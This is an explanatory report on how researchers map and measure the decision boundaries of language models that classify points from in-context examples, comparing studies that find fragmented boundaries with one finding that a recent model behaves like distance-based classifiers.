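# Rough decision boundaries in language models that learn from examples in the prompt

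## How a language model's decision boundary is drawn and measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training on a very large body of writing sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. After training, a user can often get the model to do a new task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. This is called in-context learning, and the worked examples are called in-context examples.

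Classification is a convenient task for studying how language models learn from examples in the prompt. The examples are inputs with labels, and the model has to label a new input. If each input is a pair of numbers, it is also a point on a plane. An experimenter can then ask the model to label many points and colour each one by the answer. The decision boundary is the line where the colour changes. Drawing it is a classical way to see how a classifier (any program that assigns labels) labels points between the examples it has seen.

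Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, drew such maps for language models and found them fragmented, even on tasks where a straight line can separate the classes. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, mapped a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and found that in two dimensions it predicts much like simple distance-based classifiers, which label a point by the labels of nearby examples. Whether these findings conflict depends largely on how one draws the map and what one measures on it.

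### One prompt, one label

The prompt that Zhao and colleagues print begins with a short instruction to predict the label of a new pair of numbers and answer only "Foo" or "Bar". In the in-context examples that follow, the pairs (64, 24), (34, 41) and (71, 66) are labeled Bar, and (96, 49) and (21, 56) are labeled Foo. The prompt ends with the query point, which is another pair with its label left blank. "Foo" and "Bar" are programmers' filler words with no connection to the numbers, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples.

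The model gives a raw score, called a logit, to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues compare only the logits of the tokens for Foo and Bar, and take the label with the larger one as the prediction. With more than two labels, the predicted label is the i whose token, c(i), has the highest logit.

Suppose the label Foo has a logit of 12.1 and Bar has a logit of 11.6. The model's answer is Foo, and it would still be Foo if Bar's logit were 3. The size of the gap matters only when calculating a probability. Normalised over the two labels, the probability of Foo is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is Foo's logit minus Bar's. This is about 0.62 for a gap of 0.5 and exactly 0.5 for a gap of zero.

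The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the gap is zero or, with more than two labels, where the two highest-scoring labels tie. A decision region is a connected area of inputs that all receive the same label. A map of a two-label task may have only two regions with one boundary between them, but the procedure doesn't require this, and one label can have dozens of separate regions.

Logits are not always accessible, so for the closed models in their study, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, Zhao and colleagues used the generated token as the prediction. The token shows which side of the boundary the query point is on, but not how far it is from the boundary.

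### From single answers to a map

The probing procedure repeats this one step many times.

1. Fix the in-context examples. Zhao and colleagues draw the same number for each label and write them into the prompt. Their main comparison of models uses 128 examples, and other runs go from 8 to 256.
2. Lay a grid over the range of the examples. Take the smallest and largest value of each number and place G evenly spaced values from one to the other, (max − min)/(G − 1) apart. In the five-example prompt above, the first number runs from 21 to 96, so with G = 50 the columns of the grid lie 75/49, or about 1.5, apart.
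3. Query every grid point. Each one goes at the end of its own copy of the prompt, behind identical examples. A 50 by 50 grid needs 2,500 queries.
4. Colour each grid point by the label it received.

These maps show the boundary only indirectly, somewhere between neighbouring cells with different colours. An island of the wrong label that is narrower than the grid spacing either falls between the points and is missed, or contains one point and appears as a whole cell. Single-cell specks are therefore at the limit of what the method can resolve.

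Nearly all of this work uses only two features because a grid with G points per feature requires G^d queries for d features. At G = 50, that is 2,500 queries for two features, 125,000 for three, and about 10^17 for ten.

Other researchers have varied the method, and the differences matter when comparing results. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) restricted the inputs to pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 and queried all 10,000 pairs, so no possible input went untested. They also replaced "Foo" and "Bar" with "Baz" and "Rud", which are rarer in the text that models train on.

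Garnelo and Czarnecki used a coarser grid and a wider range of shapes. They built 20 two-dimensional tasks, including checkerboards, spirals and interleaved half-moons, put 60 fixed in-context examples in each prompt, and had the model label a 20 by 20 grid. They shuffled the 400 grid points and sent them in chunks, and the model wrote its labels as text under default sampling settings, which made its choice of each word partly random. A point's label could therefore in principle depend on chance or on which other query points were in the same chunk. Reading the logits for a single query point avoids both effects.

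The same paper also tested the effect of chunking on eleven real tabular datasets. Garnelo and Czarnecki sent each dataset's test rows all at once, then in halves, then in quarters. The mean score barely changed (0.422, 0.412 and 0.407, on a scale where 0 is guessing the most common label and 1 is the best conventional method). This is fairly good evidence that the number of labels per query has little effect on average accuracy. Chunking might still scatter a few odd cells over a map, because average accuracy is a poor way to detect them, as the worked example below shows.

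### Classifiers for comparison

A language model's map is hard to judge on its own, so researchers train conventional classifiers on the same examples and map their decision boundaries for comparison.

The simplest of these is nearest neighbours, which finds the k examples closest to the query point and takes a majority vote. Zhao and colleagues use k = 5; Garnelo and Czarnecki use 1, 5 and 10. The choice of k has a visible effect. With k = 1, a single example with an odd label gets an island of its own, because it is the closest example to everything right around it. With k = 5 its four ordinary neighbours outvote it and the island disappears. (So a perfectly standard method can draw a rough map. "Rough" and "unlike a conventional classifier" are separate charges.)

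A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two labels, and only the examples close to the boundary determine its position. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are, lets the boundary curve. Zhao and colleagues list a radial basis function kernel for the classifiers behind their maps. With this kernel, similarity falls smoothly as distance increases.

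A Gaussian process treats the unknown rule as a random smooth function and works out which functions fit the examples. Each example influences the predictions at nearby points, and a setting called the length scale controls how quickly this influence fades with distance. With the most common kernel, the similarity between two points is 61% at a distance of one length scale and about 1% at three. A short length scale makes the method very local, similar to nearest neighbours, while a long one smooths the boundary.

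The small neural network in the Zhao comparison has two hidden layers of 256 units each. It is trained from scratch on the in-context examples alone, so its weights change, unlike those of the language model.

These methods also serve as baselines outside classification. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the values of functions drawn from known Gaussian processes. They used the error of Gaussian process regression as a lower bound for any learner, and the error of the one-nearest-neighbour rule as an upper reference point.

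Grid agreement compares two maps by the share of grid points on which two classifiers give the same label. Garnelo and Czarnecki rely on this measure. It is simple to compute, but readers can easily infer too much from it because it doesn't show where the differing points lie. These points may form one solid strip along the boundary, where two reasonable methods would differ, or they may be scattered across the map as specks.

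### Roughness and prompt instability

A decision boundary is rough when, on a single map drawn from one fixed prompt, its edge is jagged or small islands of one label sit inside the region of the other. Prompt instability is a change in the map when the experimenter reorders, relabels or reformats the same examples. People easily confuse the two, partly because the same models tend to show both. Zhao and colleagues shuffled 32 examples into five different orders for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and got visibly different maps. When they swapped the names "Foo" and "Bar", predictions flipped.

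However, roughness and prompt instability do not always go together. Confavreux and colleagues gave the same model a balanced set of examples in strict alternation, one from class 1 and then one from class 2. The model then answered class 1 for every query point, including points that the prompt had labelled class 2, because it was continuing the pattern of the labels and ignoring the inputs. The resulting map has a single colour and no boundary, so its roughness is zero. Yet this is an extreme case of prompt instability, since longer and less regular orderings of the labels had little or no such effect.

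A model could also have a rough but stable boundary, with the same ragged edge and the same islands however the examples are arranged. Roughness can be measured from one map, but measuring instability takes at least two, made with different arrangements of the examples. Instability can then be measured by the share of grid points that get the same label in both maps, with a lower share meaning a less stable boundary.

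### Measures of roughness

Zhao and colleagues judge their maps by eye and don't measure the roughness. Researchers who study image classifiers had already developed a measure, which Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues described in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). An image is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, too many to cover with a grid, so they picked three images at random from the training data and placed a grid on the plane through them. They labelled the grid points with the classifier and counted the connected regions of a single label. The fragmentation score is the average count over 1,000 such triplets.

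Somepalli and colleagues measured fragmentation to study a puzzle about network size. As a network gets wider, its error on new images can fall, then rise, then fall again, with the rise peaking near the width at which the network can only just fit all of its training data. They trained networks of many widths on images, 20% of which they had deliberately mislabeled, and fragmentation peaked sharply at that same width. They also measured how far two training runs agree about the same plane, using a reproducibility score that is equivalent to grid agreement. At the critical width, reproducibility fell as fragmentation rose. It took both measures to show that rough maps were also unstable in this setting.

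Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, repeated the count with 2,500 points per plane and again found that it correlated with test error. They also measured how much of the plane the stray regions cover. They then tested how well each measure predicted the gap between performance on training data and on new data, using a benchmark of trained image classifiers. On the held-out tasks, the two measures based on area averaged 25.9 and the plain count averaged 17.0 (higher is better), so the size of the stray regions apparently provides information that their number does not.

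Image classifiers with more fragmented decision maps tended to make more test errors, but this link may not hold for in-context learning. When Zhao and colleagues added more examples to the prompt, accuracy rose while the maps stayed fragmented.

An even simpler measure for the grids in this literature is the neighbour disagreement rate, the share of adjacent pairs of grid points (side by side or one above the other) that receive different labels. This report introduces the measure for clarity, and it does not come from the 2024 study. Confavreux and colleagues published a similar measure they call smoothness, which is 1 minus the share of grid points whose label differs from those of at least two of their four neighbours.

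A 50 by 50 grid has 49 side-by-side pairs in each row and 49 vertical pairs in each column, which makes 2 × 50 × 49 = 4,900 adjacent pairs. If the true boundary is a vertical line down the middle and the model finds it exactly, the line splits one pair in each row, 50 in all, and the neighbour disagreement rate is 1.0%.

Suppose we flip 60 single cells to the wrong label, all of them away from the edges of the grid, from the boundary and from each other. Each flipped cell disagrees with its four neighbours, which adds 240 disagreeing pairs and brings the total to 290 out of 4,900, or 5.9%. That is nearly six times the rate of the clean map, but accuracy over the grid drops only to 2,440 out of 2,500, or 97.6%.

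The table compares this map with three others. Its second row describes a nearly straight edge in slightly the wrong place, one column off in forty of the map's rows and two columns off in the other ten. Its last row describes a comb-shaped edge that juts out five cells in every second row of the map.

| Map on a 50 by 50 grid | Wrong cells | Accuracy over the grid | Pairs that disagree | Neighbour disagreement rate | Regions |
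|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight edge in the right place | 0 | 100% | 50 | 1.0% | 2 |
| Nearly straight edge, slightly misplaced | 60 | 97.6% | 51 | 1.0% | 2 |
| Right edge, plus 60 islands | 60 | 97.6% | 290 | 5.9% | 62 |
| Comb-shaped edge | 125 | 95.0% | 295 | 6.0% | 2 |

The second and third maps have identical accuracy but look very different. The third and fourth have almost the same disagreement rate, and only the number of regions distinguishes them, because the teeth of a comb are all connected to the main region. Telling islands from a jagged edge therefore requires both the disagreement rate and the number of regions. Like high accuracy, high grid agreement with a smooth classifier does not rule out a rough boundary. The map with 60 islands agrees with the clean one on 97.6% of the grid.

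The disagreement rate also has weaknesses, because it depends on the grid's resolution and the boundary's angle. The same vertical line scores 2.6% on a 20 by 20 grid and 0.5% on a 100 by 100 grid. A straight diagonal crosses a square grid as a staircase, so it splits 98 pairs on the 50 by 50 grid, or 2.0%, twice the rate of the vertical line. The angle affects the smoothness measure more. On the 50 by 50 grid, the map with 60 islands scores 0.976 and the straight diagonal 0.961, so the diagonal scores as rougher. Either measure is meaningful only when compared with the score of the true boundary, or of a comparison classifier, on the same grid.

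An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the islands. Zhao and colleagues measure accuracy on 100 held-out points. If such points were spread evenly over the grid, the map with 60 islands would get 2.4 of them wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About one test set in eleven would contain no errors, and three in ten would contain at most one. Averaging over several test sets would give a more precise estimate of the map's 97.6% accuracy, but it would not distinguish the islands from the slightly misplaced straight edge, which has the same accuracy.

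Test points come from the same clusters as the in-context examples, whereas the grid evenly covers the whole rectangle around those clusters, including corners that contain no data. An island in one of those corners doesn't lower test accuracy.

A more basic problem is that roughness concerns neighbouring points, and a small test set contains few pairs of neighbours. A random sample of 100 of the 2,500 cells contains, on average, fewer than eight adjacent pairs. At a disagreement rate of 5.9%, the expected number of those pairs with different labels is about 0.5.

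## The case that the boundaries are rough

In a study presented at NeurIPS 2024, Zhao and colleagues treat in-context learning as a learning algorithm that takes labelled examples and produces a classifier, which researchers can inspect like any other. The fragmented maps surprised them because a support vector machine learns a smooth boundary from fewer examples on a task that a straight line can solve.

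### The tasks and the models

The three tasks come from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. In the linear task, each label's points form normally distributed clusters around the corners of a square, and a straight line separates the two labels. In the circle task, one label lies on a large circle and the other on a smaller circle inside it. The moon task has two interleaving half circles, with random noise added.

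The linear task provides most of the evidence, because the other two tasks can be inherently hard. In the test versions of the circle task, the inner circle's radius is between 50% and 90% of the outer one's. At 90%, the gap between the circles is a tenth of the outer radius, which is about the distance between neighbouring examples on the outer circle when 64 are spread around each circle. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier would probably draw a ragged edge in such a narrow gap, so a ragged edge from a language model would be weak evidence of a problem with the model.

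Rough boundaries are harder to justify on the linear task. There is still some reason for a very local method to draw an island, because normally distributed clusters have no hard edge and a stray example can land close to the other label's cluster. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare the language models with conventional classifiers on the same kind of task: a decision tree limited to three levels of yes-or-no splits, five-nearest-neighbours, a support vector machine and a small neural network. These classifiers drew smoother boundaries than the language models.

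The study covers seven language models. Five are open: a version of Meta's Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion weights, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion, Llama 3 with 8 billion, and Mistral 7B. The other two, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, are closed models from OpenAI. In the main comparison, each prompt contains 64 examples per label. To save computing power, the researchers reduced the precision of the open models' weights to 8 bits, and they tested separately how precision affects the map.

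### What the maps show

The main comparison covers six of the models on the linear task. All six maps, including GPT-4o's, have fragmented regions. The maps for the circle and moon tasks are also irregular, and Zhao and colleagues report the same for text classification.

This result is more convincing because it holds under two ways of reading a label. For the closed models, the prediction is the word the model generates. If a model gives Foo a probability of 0.62 throughout some area and samples its word from those probabilities, about 38% of the cells there will come out as Bar, scattered at random, even though the model's preference for Foo never changes. Fragments on GPT-4o's map could therefore be partly chance. But for the open models, the researchers compare two logits, which involves no random choice, and those maps are fragmented too.

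The maps also differ considerably between models. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models differ in how well they can interpret the same data. The variation also counts against the idea that a few odd examples cause all the islands, since islands caused by those examples would tend to appear in the same places on every map.

Larger models did not have visibly smoother boundaries, though they tended to be more accurate, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model was often the least accurate. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differ in training data, design and age. Only Llama 2 appears at several sizes, with three models, one of them a pruned copy, so a moderate trend could easily go undetected. In the maps, going from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, or to GPT-4o, did not remove the roughness.

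A smooth boundary does not seem to require a large model either. Zhao and colleagues trained four small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) from scratch, only on in-context classification. The largest had 9.7 million parameters, about 700 times fewer than Llama 2 7B. These networks learned smooth boundaries on the moon task, and the smaller ones generalised better than the larger ones. So a transformer can learn a smooth boundary from examples in its input, at least after training on that kind of task.

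### Accuracy rises and the fragments remain

Accuracy tended to rise with the number of examples, as one would expect. The researchers measured it on held-out points from each task, averaged over five random seeds, and compared the models with a support vector machine and a small neural network. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, accuracy rose much as it did for the two conventional methods.

The maps did not improve to match. Llama 2 7B's map was fragmented with 8 examples in the prompt and still fragmented with 256.

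These two results come from different models. The maps from 8 to 256 examples are for Llama 2 7B, while the models whose accuracy kept pace with the conventional methods are Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The study's case would be stronger if it had mapped one of those two across the whole range. Still, Llama 3 8B's maps elsewhere in the paper are rough, so high accuracy and fragmentation seem to occur together in a single model.

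The mismatch between clustered test points and an evenly spread grid can hide far more errors than the 60 islands in the previous section.

Suppose the two labels form round clusters with a standard deviation of 1, centred on opposite corners of a square with sides of 4. With 64 examples per cluster, the grid would be about 8.7 units wide and 8.7 units high. Discs with a radius of 2 around the two centres would together hold about 86% of the test points but cover only a third of the grid.

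Suppose that with few examples in the prompt, the model mislabels 10% of points everywhere, so its accuracy is 90% on both the test points and the grid. More examples then cut the error inside the discs to 1% but leave it at 10% outside. Accuracy on the test points rises to about 97.8%, which suggests the model has nearly mastered the task. Accuracy on the grid rises only to 93%, and the map still has about 175 wrong cells, nearly all of them outside the discs.

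This would produce the pattern that Zhao and colleagues report, but it remains one possible explanation because they don't say how many of their fragments lie in crowded parts of the map and how many in empty parts. That division affects how worried we should be. An ordinary user's inputs would seldom land on an island far from any data, but islands among the examples would affect them. Those islands would also reduce accuracy more, so a model as accurate as a support vector machine can't have very many of them.

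### What the authors conclude

Zhao and colleagues conclude that small changes to an input can change its label because the regions are fragmented. They write that this raises concerns about the reliability of language models and their practical deployment, since even when test accuracy is high, "the underlying decision boundary lacks generalization".

A small change to an input can flip its label in any classifier, since any boundary has inputs right next to it. Fragmentation makes this more common by putting many more inputs next to a boundary. This is easy to check on the 50 by 50 maps from the previous section. With a straight vertical boundary, 100 of the 2,500 cells, or 4%, touch a cell with the other label. Adding 60 single-cell islands, spaced so that no two share a neighbour, raises the number to 400, or 16%. The labels of these inputs can flip after a move of one grid step, which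 is about 2% of the range.

"Lacks generalization" is harder to accept as it stands. In machine learning, generalisation usually means performance on new data from the same source as the examples, and the better models in the study generalise well by that standard. The phrase makes sense if it refers to the rule that the model applies across the whole plane. Someone who understood that a straight line separates the labels would apply that line everywhere, including the empty corners. A fragmented map is good evidence that the model is not doing this. It is less obvious that it should, because the examples provide little information about the corners, and a nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't fit a line either.

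Zhao and colleagues mapped the model's decisions over fixed grids and did not test adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets them wrong. Such a test would start from inputs that the model labels correctly and search for the smallest change that flips each label. They do say in the abstract that their methods for smoothing the boundary, mainly fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights) and a careful choice of extra examples, offer practical improvements in robustness. Their evidence is smoother maps and, for the extra examples, higher test accuracy. In the required NeurIPS checklist, they answered that the work has no societal impact, which suits a diagnostic study better than a security warning.

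So the claim about reliability is an inference from the shape of the maps. The inference is reasonable for inputs that vary slightly by accident, such as noisy measurements. But a picture of a plane may not show the distances and directions needed to judge how much the inference implies about an attacker.

### Judging the maps by eye

The obvious complaint about the study is that its maps come without a roughness score or a count of regions.

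Zhao and colleagues come closest to a defence in their answer to the NeurIPS checklist question about error bars. They say they leave error bars off some plots because the work visualises boundaries for qualitative understanding, and they cite the additional maps in the appendix as support. They do give error bars for accuracy.

This is a fair defence of the central finding. On the linear task, a good map has two solid regions, so readers can see without a statistic that a patchy map is different. Repeating the test across models, tasks and prompts is also a sensible way to show that the first map was not a fluke.

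It works much less well for comparisons, and several of the paper's findings are comparisons. For example, if the neighbour disagreement rate fell from 12% with 8 examples to 6% with 256, both maps would look fragmented even though the roughness had halved. The right conclusion would be that more examples help a lot but not enough. The paper is careful in its heading for this result, claiming only that more examples do not guarantee smoother boundaries. The finding that model size and smoothness have no clear correlation has the same weakness, since it depends on ranking maps that are all rough.

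This would be easy to fix, because a disagreement rate or a count of regions can be computed from the 2,500 labels already in each map. Zhao and colleagues have released their code, so anyone who can run the open models could redraw the maps and score them.

### Newer models

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the open ones has more than 13 billion parameters. The paper recommends future work on a more diverse set of models to validate and extend the findings. Models have improved so much since then that the 2024 maps can't establish how a current model behaves.

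No strict repeat on newer models seems to have appeared, although a preprint is easy to miss. Such a repeat would use the same three tasks with 128 examples, one query per prompt and a 50 by 50 grid. Most related work addresses other questions. Confavreux and colleagues mapped Llama 3 8B, which was already in the 2024 study, and Akata and colleagues' function-prediction experiments have no decision regions to compare.

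Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, cite the 2024 study and object that it simplifies the problem to a toy scenario, binary classification. A language model normally writes whole sequences of tokens, they argue, so its true decision boundary runs between all the sequences it could produce. For one model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and answers of up to 32,768 tokens, they put the number of decision regions at about 10^169,790. Nobody can map that directly. Their alternative is to measure how close the contest is at each input:

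potential = (log-likelihood of the most likely sequence − log-likelihood of the second most likely)²

The boundary is the set of inputs where this potential is zero, and they estimate it from a limited number of sampled sequences.

This objection limits what the 2024 maps describe, but it does not show that they are wrong. When the answer is a single token and the two labels are the most likely answers, the two definitions give the same boundary. In the earlier example, with a logit of 12.1 for Foo and 11.6 for Bar, the difference in log-likelihood is 0.5 and the potential is 0.25. The potential is zero exactly where the logits are equal. Liang and colleagues are right, though, that a boundary between "Foo" and "Bar" is a very small part of how a language model behaves, and a rough one does not necessarily mean that the model is erratic when it writes at length.

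Garnelo and Czarnecki ran the closest test on a newer model. They mapped Claude Opus 4.6 and also ran their two-dimensional tasks on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The main text of their paper does not cite the 2024 study, and their design would hide some of the roughness that Zhao and colleagues looked for, partly because it uses a coarser grid. An island the size of one cell on a 50 by 50 grid has only about a 15% chance of containing a point of a 20 by 20 grid, so a 20 by 20 map would show about nine of 60 such islands.

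The larger difference is that Garnelo and Czarnecki ran each task ten times and gave each grid point the majority label. Voting removes specks that move around between runs, but keeps islands that stay in the same place in every run. If each run mislabelled a random 20% of the points, independently of the others, the vote would mislabel only about 2% (with ties broken at random). The map could therefore look clean after voting even if all ten runs were speckled.

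## The case that the model acts as an ordinary distance-based classifier

Garnelo and Czarnecki argue that a language model labels points on a plane much as an ordinary distance-based classifier does. If they are right, the model's rough decision boundaries are less surprising, because some of those classifiers produce them too.

They make this claim only for datasets with two features. On their benchmark of mostly real datasets with more features, no classical model matched more than 64.8% of the language model's predictions.

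### The two-dimensional experiment

Some of the 20 tasks have simple shapes, such as two, three or four round clusters, or two labels on either side of a line. Others are much harder, including checkerboards with three or four squares to a side, a pair of spirals, four stripes, a wedge, and a disc inside two rings. The tasks also include clean and noisy versions of the moons, the circles and an XOR pattern, where the label depends on whether the two numbers have the same sign.

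For each task, Garnelo and Czarnecki generated 200 labelled points and drew the 60 in-context examples from them at random. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the 20 by 20 grid in four calls of 100 points each. Each point's final label was the majority vote of ten runs, which differed only in the order of the grid points. The whole suite took 800 calls, and the input cost less than $10.

They compared the resulting maps with those of 252 classical models and ranked the models by grid agreement with Claude. The models were different configurations of standard methods, including 21 Gaussian processes, 13 nearest-neighbour classifiers and 10 support vector machines, along with linear models, decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks. Four were dummy classifiers that ignore the inputs.

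A Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel agreed with Claude most often, on 91.6% of grid points across the 20 tasks. The next four classifiers in the ranking were also Gaussian processes. One-nearest-neighbour agreed on 91.0%.

With the winning Matérn kernel, two points a distance r apart have

similarity = (1 + √3 r/ℓ) × e^(−√3 r/ℓ)

where ℓ is the length scale. Similarity drops to 48% at one length scale, 14% at two and 3% at three. Compared with the most common kernel, this one favours functions that are less smooth.

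The winning model's length scale was 1, measured in standard deviations of each feature. If the examples are spread evenly over a square, one standard deviation is about 29% of the square's width, so a "local" method can still use examples from a fairly large neighbourhood. However, scikit-learn by default treats the user's length scale as a starting value and adjusts it to fit the examples. Unless Garnelo and Czarnecki switched this off, the winning model may have used a different length scale on every task. This adjustment could also help explain why Gaussian processes took all of the top five places, since several of them may have ended up with nearly the same settings.

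Claude and the best Gaussian process usually produced the same broad regions. Their predictions differed mostly near decision boundaries or where the task itself was ambiguous.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also compared each method's accuracy from task to task, which they rightly treat as weaker evidence than grid agreement. Gaussian processes and nearest neighbours were again close to the language model.

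When the two-dimensional experiment was repeated with Qwen3-235B, the classical models that matched it best differed from those that best matched Claude, but they were all distance-based. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one company's model, although two models are a small sample.

Garnelo's listed affiliation is Fundamental Technologies, a company that builds models for tabular data and benefits if general-purpose language models turn out to be bad at this work. It launched in February 2026 with $255 million in funding and a model called Nexus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fundamental launches with $255M and an AI model optimized for tabular data* (2026). Czarnecki lists a different affiliation, Voylab, but co-wrote Fundamental's white paper, *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*, with Garnelo, and they cite it when they recommend purpose-built models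 for tables. This commercial connection gives little reason to doubt the two-dimensional result, because that result is the part of the study most favorable to language models. The paper also includes the code for all 20 tasks and the classifiers' settings, which makes the result fairly easy to check.

### How to read 91.6% agreement

Claude and the Gaussian process agreed on 91.6% of the grid's 400 points, so they gave different labels at about 34 points per task. Claude and one-nearest-neighbour differed at 36. This gap of two or three points per task is too small to show which method Claude resembles more.

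Moving a straight vertical boundary by one column changes 20 labels on this grid, so a difference of 34 points from the Gaussian process is like shifting the boundary by a bit less than two columns. The 34 points could also be isolated specks, which would raise the neighbour disagreement rate on a map with a straight vertical boundary from 2.6% to 20.5%.

The disagreements are mostly near boundaries, which is evidence against specks, but the strength of that evidence depends on the task. On a checkerboard with four squares to a side, about half of all grid points are right next to a point with the other label, so almost any disagreement would count as near a boundary.

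A bigger difficulty is that accurate classifiers agree whatever their method. If two classifiers each label 95% of a grid correctly, they must agree on at least 90% of it. With two labels and unrelated errors, they would agree on 90.5%. When the labels form two well-separated clusters, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine and a straight-line classifier will all put the boundary somewhere in the gap, so their maps will look much alike.

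So the easy tasks raise the average but provide little evidence about how the language model works. For example, agreement of 98% on ten easy tasks and 85.2% on ten hard ones would average 91.6%. Claude would then differ from the Gaussian process at 8 points on each easy task and 59 on each hard one, so the match on the hard tasks would be much looser than the average suggests.

The ranking is better evidence than the percentage. All 252 models had the same tasks, so a task on which they all produce the same map does not affect their order. Still, the ranking partly reflects which methods can produce the shapes at all. Straight lines cannot separate the labels in 15 of the 20 tasks, so linear classifiers were bound to do badly. The Gaussian processes' lead over random forests, boosted trees and neural networks is more informative, because those methods can also produce complicated boundaries.

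A sharper test would use only the grid points where the classical models disagree, and count how often each one gives the same label as the language model. This would keep easy points from inflating the agreement, and it would need no new calls to Claude.

### Nearest neighbours draw jagged boundaries

One-nearest-neighbour is a very simple classifier with complicated boundaries. The five-example prompt from the start shows why, with Bar at (64, 24), (34, 41) and (71, 66), and Foo at (96, 49) and (21, 56).

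Every point on the plane gets the label of its closest example. The points equally far from two examples form a straight line, midway between them and at right angles to the line joining them. The region closest to each example therefore has straight sides, and is called a Voronoi cell. The decision boundary consists of the sides shared by a Foo cell and a Bar cell.

Two of these sides meet at about (74, 44), which gives the region of the Foo example at (96, 49) the shape of an arrowhead pointing left into the Bar region. The other Foo example's region covers the top left of the map, and its edge has a sharp corner at about (45, 64), so five examples are enough to produce three regions and two corners.

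With more examples, the boundary has more and shorter sides, at varying angles. It zigzags even when the true boundary is a straight line.

The island around a stray example is that example's whole territory, so its size depends on how close together the examples are. With 128 examples spread evenly over a 50 by 50 grid, an average territory covers about 20 grid points. With 60 examples on a 20 by 20 grid, it covers about 7.

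The two descriptions of language models can therefore both be true. A model that copied the label of the nearest example would match a distance-based classifier perfectly and still draw a jagged boundary with islands. Zhao and colleagues used five-nearest-neighbours as a baseline, so a model that resembled one-nearest-neighbour could look rough by comparison.

One-nearest-neighbour cannot produce every kind of rough map. Each of its regions contains at least one example with that region's label, so an island with no example inside it must have some other cause. Corners of the map with no examples should also look clean, because the few examples at the edge of the data divide them into large wedges. If the fragments on the 2024 maps are mostly specks in empty areas, copying the nearest label doesn't explain them. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Garnelo and Czarnecki report checking whether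 the islands contain examples, which would be a quick test of this explanation.

The models' maps in the 2024 study also differ from one another. This is evidence against a purely nearest-neighbour explanation, because a given set of examples has only one nearest-neighbour map.

Gaussian processes are harder to tell apart from a language model in this way, because a Gaussian process may give a stray example an island or smooth it over, depending on the length scale. The noisy tasks in the 2026 suite shift points after labelling them, so some examples end up on the wrong side of the boundary. These tasks could help show whether Claude is closer to one-nearest-neighbour, which draws islands around such examples, or to a smoother method.

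### Earlier evidence for and against nearest neighbours

The comparison with nearest neighbours predates both studies. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested language models on Boolean functions, which take a string of zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. The distance between two of these strings can be defined as the number of positions where they differ.

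GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 70B were given labelled strings in a prompt and asked for the label of a new string. With strings of up to seven bits, all three models were at least as accurate as a nearest-neighbour baseline. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than the baseline even with fifteen bits.

Classifiers with similar accuracy can make different predictions. Nearest neighbours was also poorly suited to some of the functions. A conjunction, for example, returns 1 only when certain bits have certain values, such as when bits 2 and 7 are 1 and bit 6 is 0. Changing bit 6 can flip the answer, but changing three irrelevant bits cannot, even though it moves the string three times as far. A model that does better than nearest neighbours on such a task is probably using more than distance.

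Bhattamishra and colleagues also found a possible mechanism in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They froze its internal weights and trained only new layers for reading the input and producing the output. They gave it sequences of 100 points. The first 20 points had random labels, and the other 80 had the labels a nearest-neighbour classifier would assign. GPT-2 predicted those 80 labels almost perfectly.

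Inside the model, they found attention heads that did much of what the task needs. An attention head is a component that gives each earlier part of the input a weight and passes on information in proportion to the weights. These heads put most of their weight on the label of the closest earlier point, which amounts to copying the nearest label. (A head that spread its weight over several nearby labels would take something like a weighted vote, which is closer to what a Gaussian process does.)

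A network of the same size with random internal weights did little better than chance, so GPT-2 must have acquired this ability from its training on text. The experiment shows that a language model can do nearest-neighbour classification, but not that it does so by default, because the researchers trained the new layers on the task itself.

Stronger evidence against a pure nearest-neighbour account comes from regression, where the model predicts a number rather than a label. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave language models 50 input-output examples and asked for the output of a new input, repeating each test 100 times. An appendix, "Is It Just Better KNN?", compares the models with 70 versions of nearest neighbours, which used 1 to 11 neighbours, five definitions of distance, and either equal or distance-based weights.

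Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 versions on every dataset in this comparison. They were the only ones to do so on Friedman #1, a standard test function with five inputs that matter. On every other dataset, the nine most accurate methods were all language models. Elsewhere in the study, however, some nearest-neighbour methods outperformed Claude 3 Opus on two datasets that the researchers generated with random neural networks.

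The model's large advantage on simple rules is hard to explain by nearness to the examples in the prompt. In one test, the output depended linearly on one of three inputs, and the model had to work out which. Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, almost as good as linear regression at 0.12. A random forest, which averages the outputs of similar examples, had an error of 5.32. One-nearest-neighbour could not get close to Claude's accuracy because it can only return an output that is already in the prompt. Claude seems to have learned the linear rule or something very similar.

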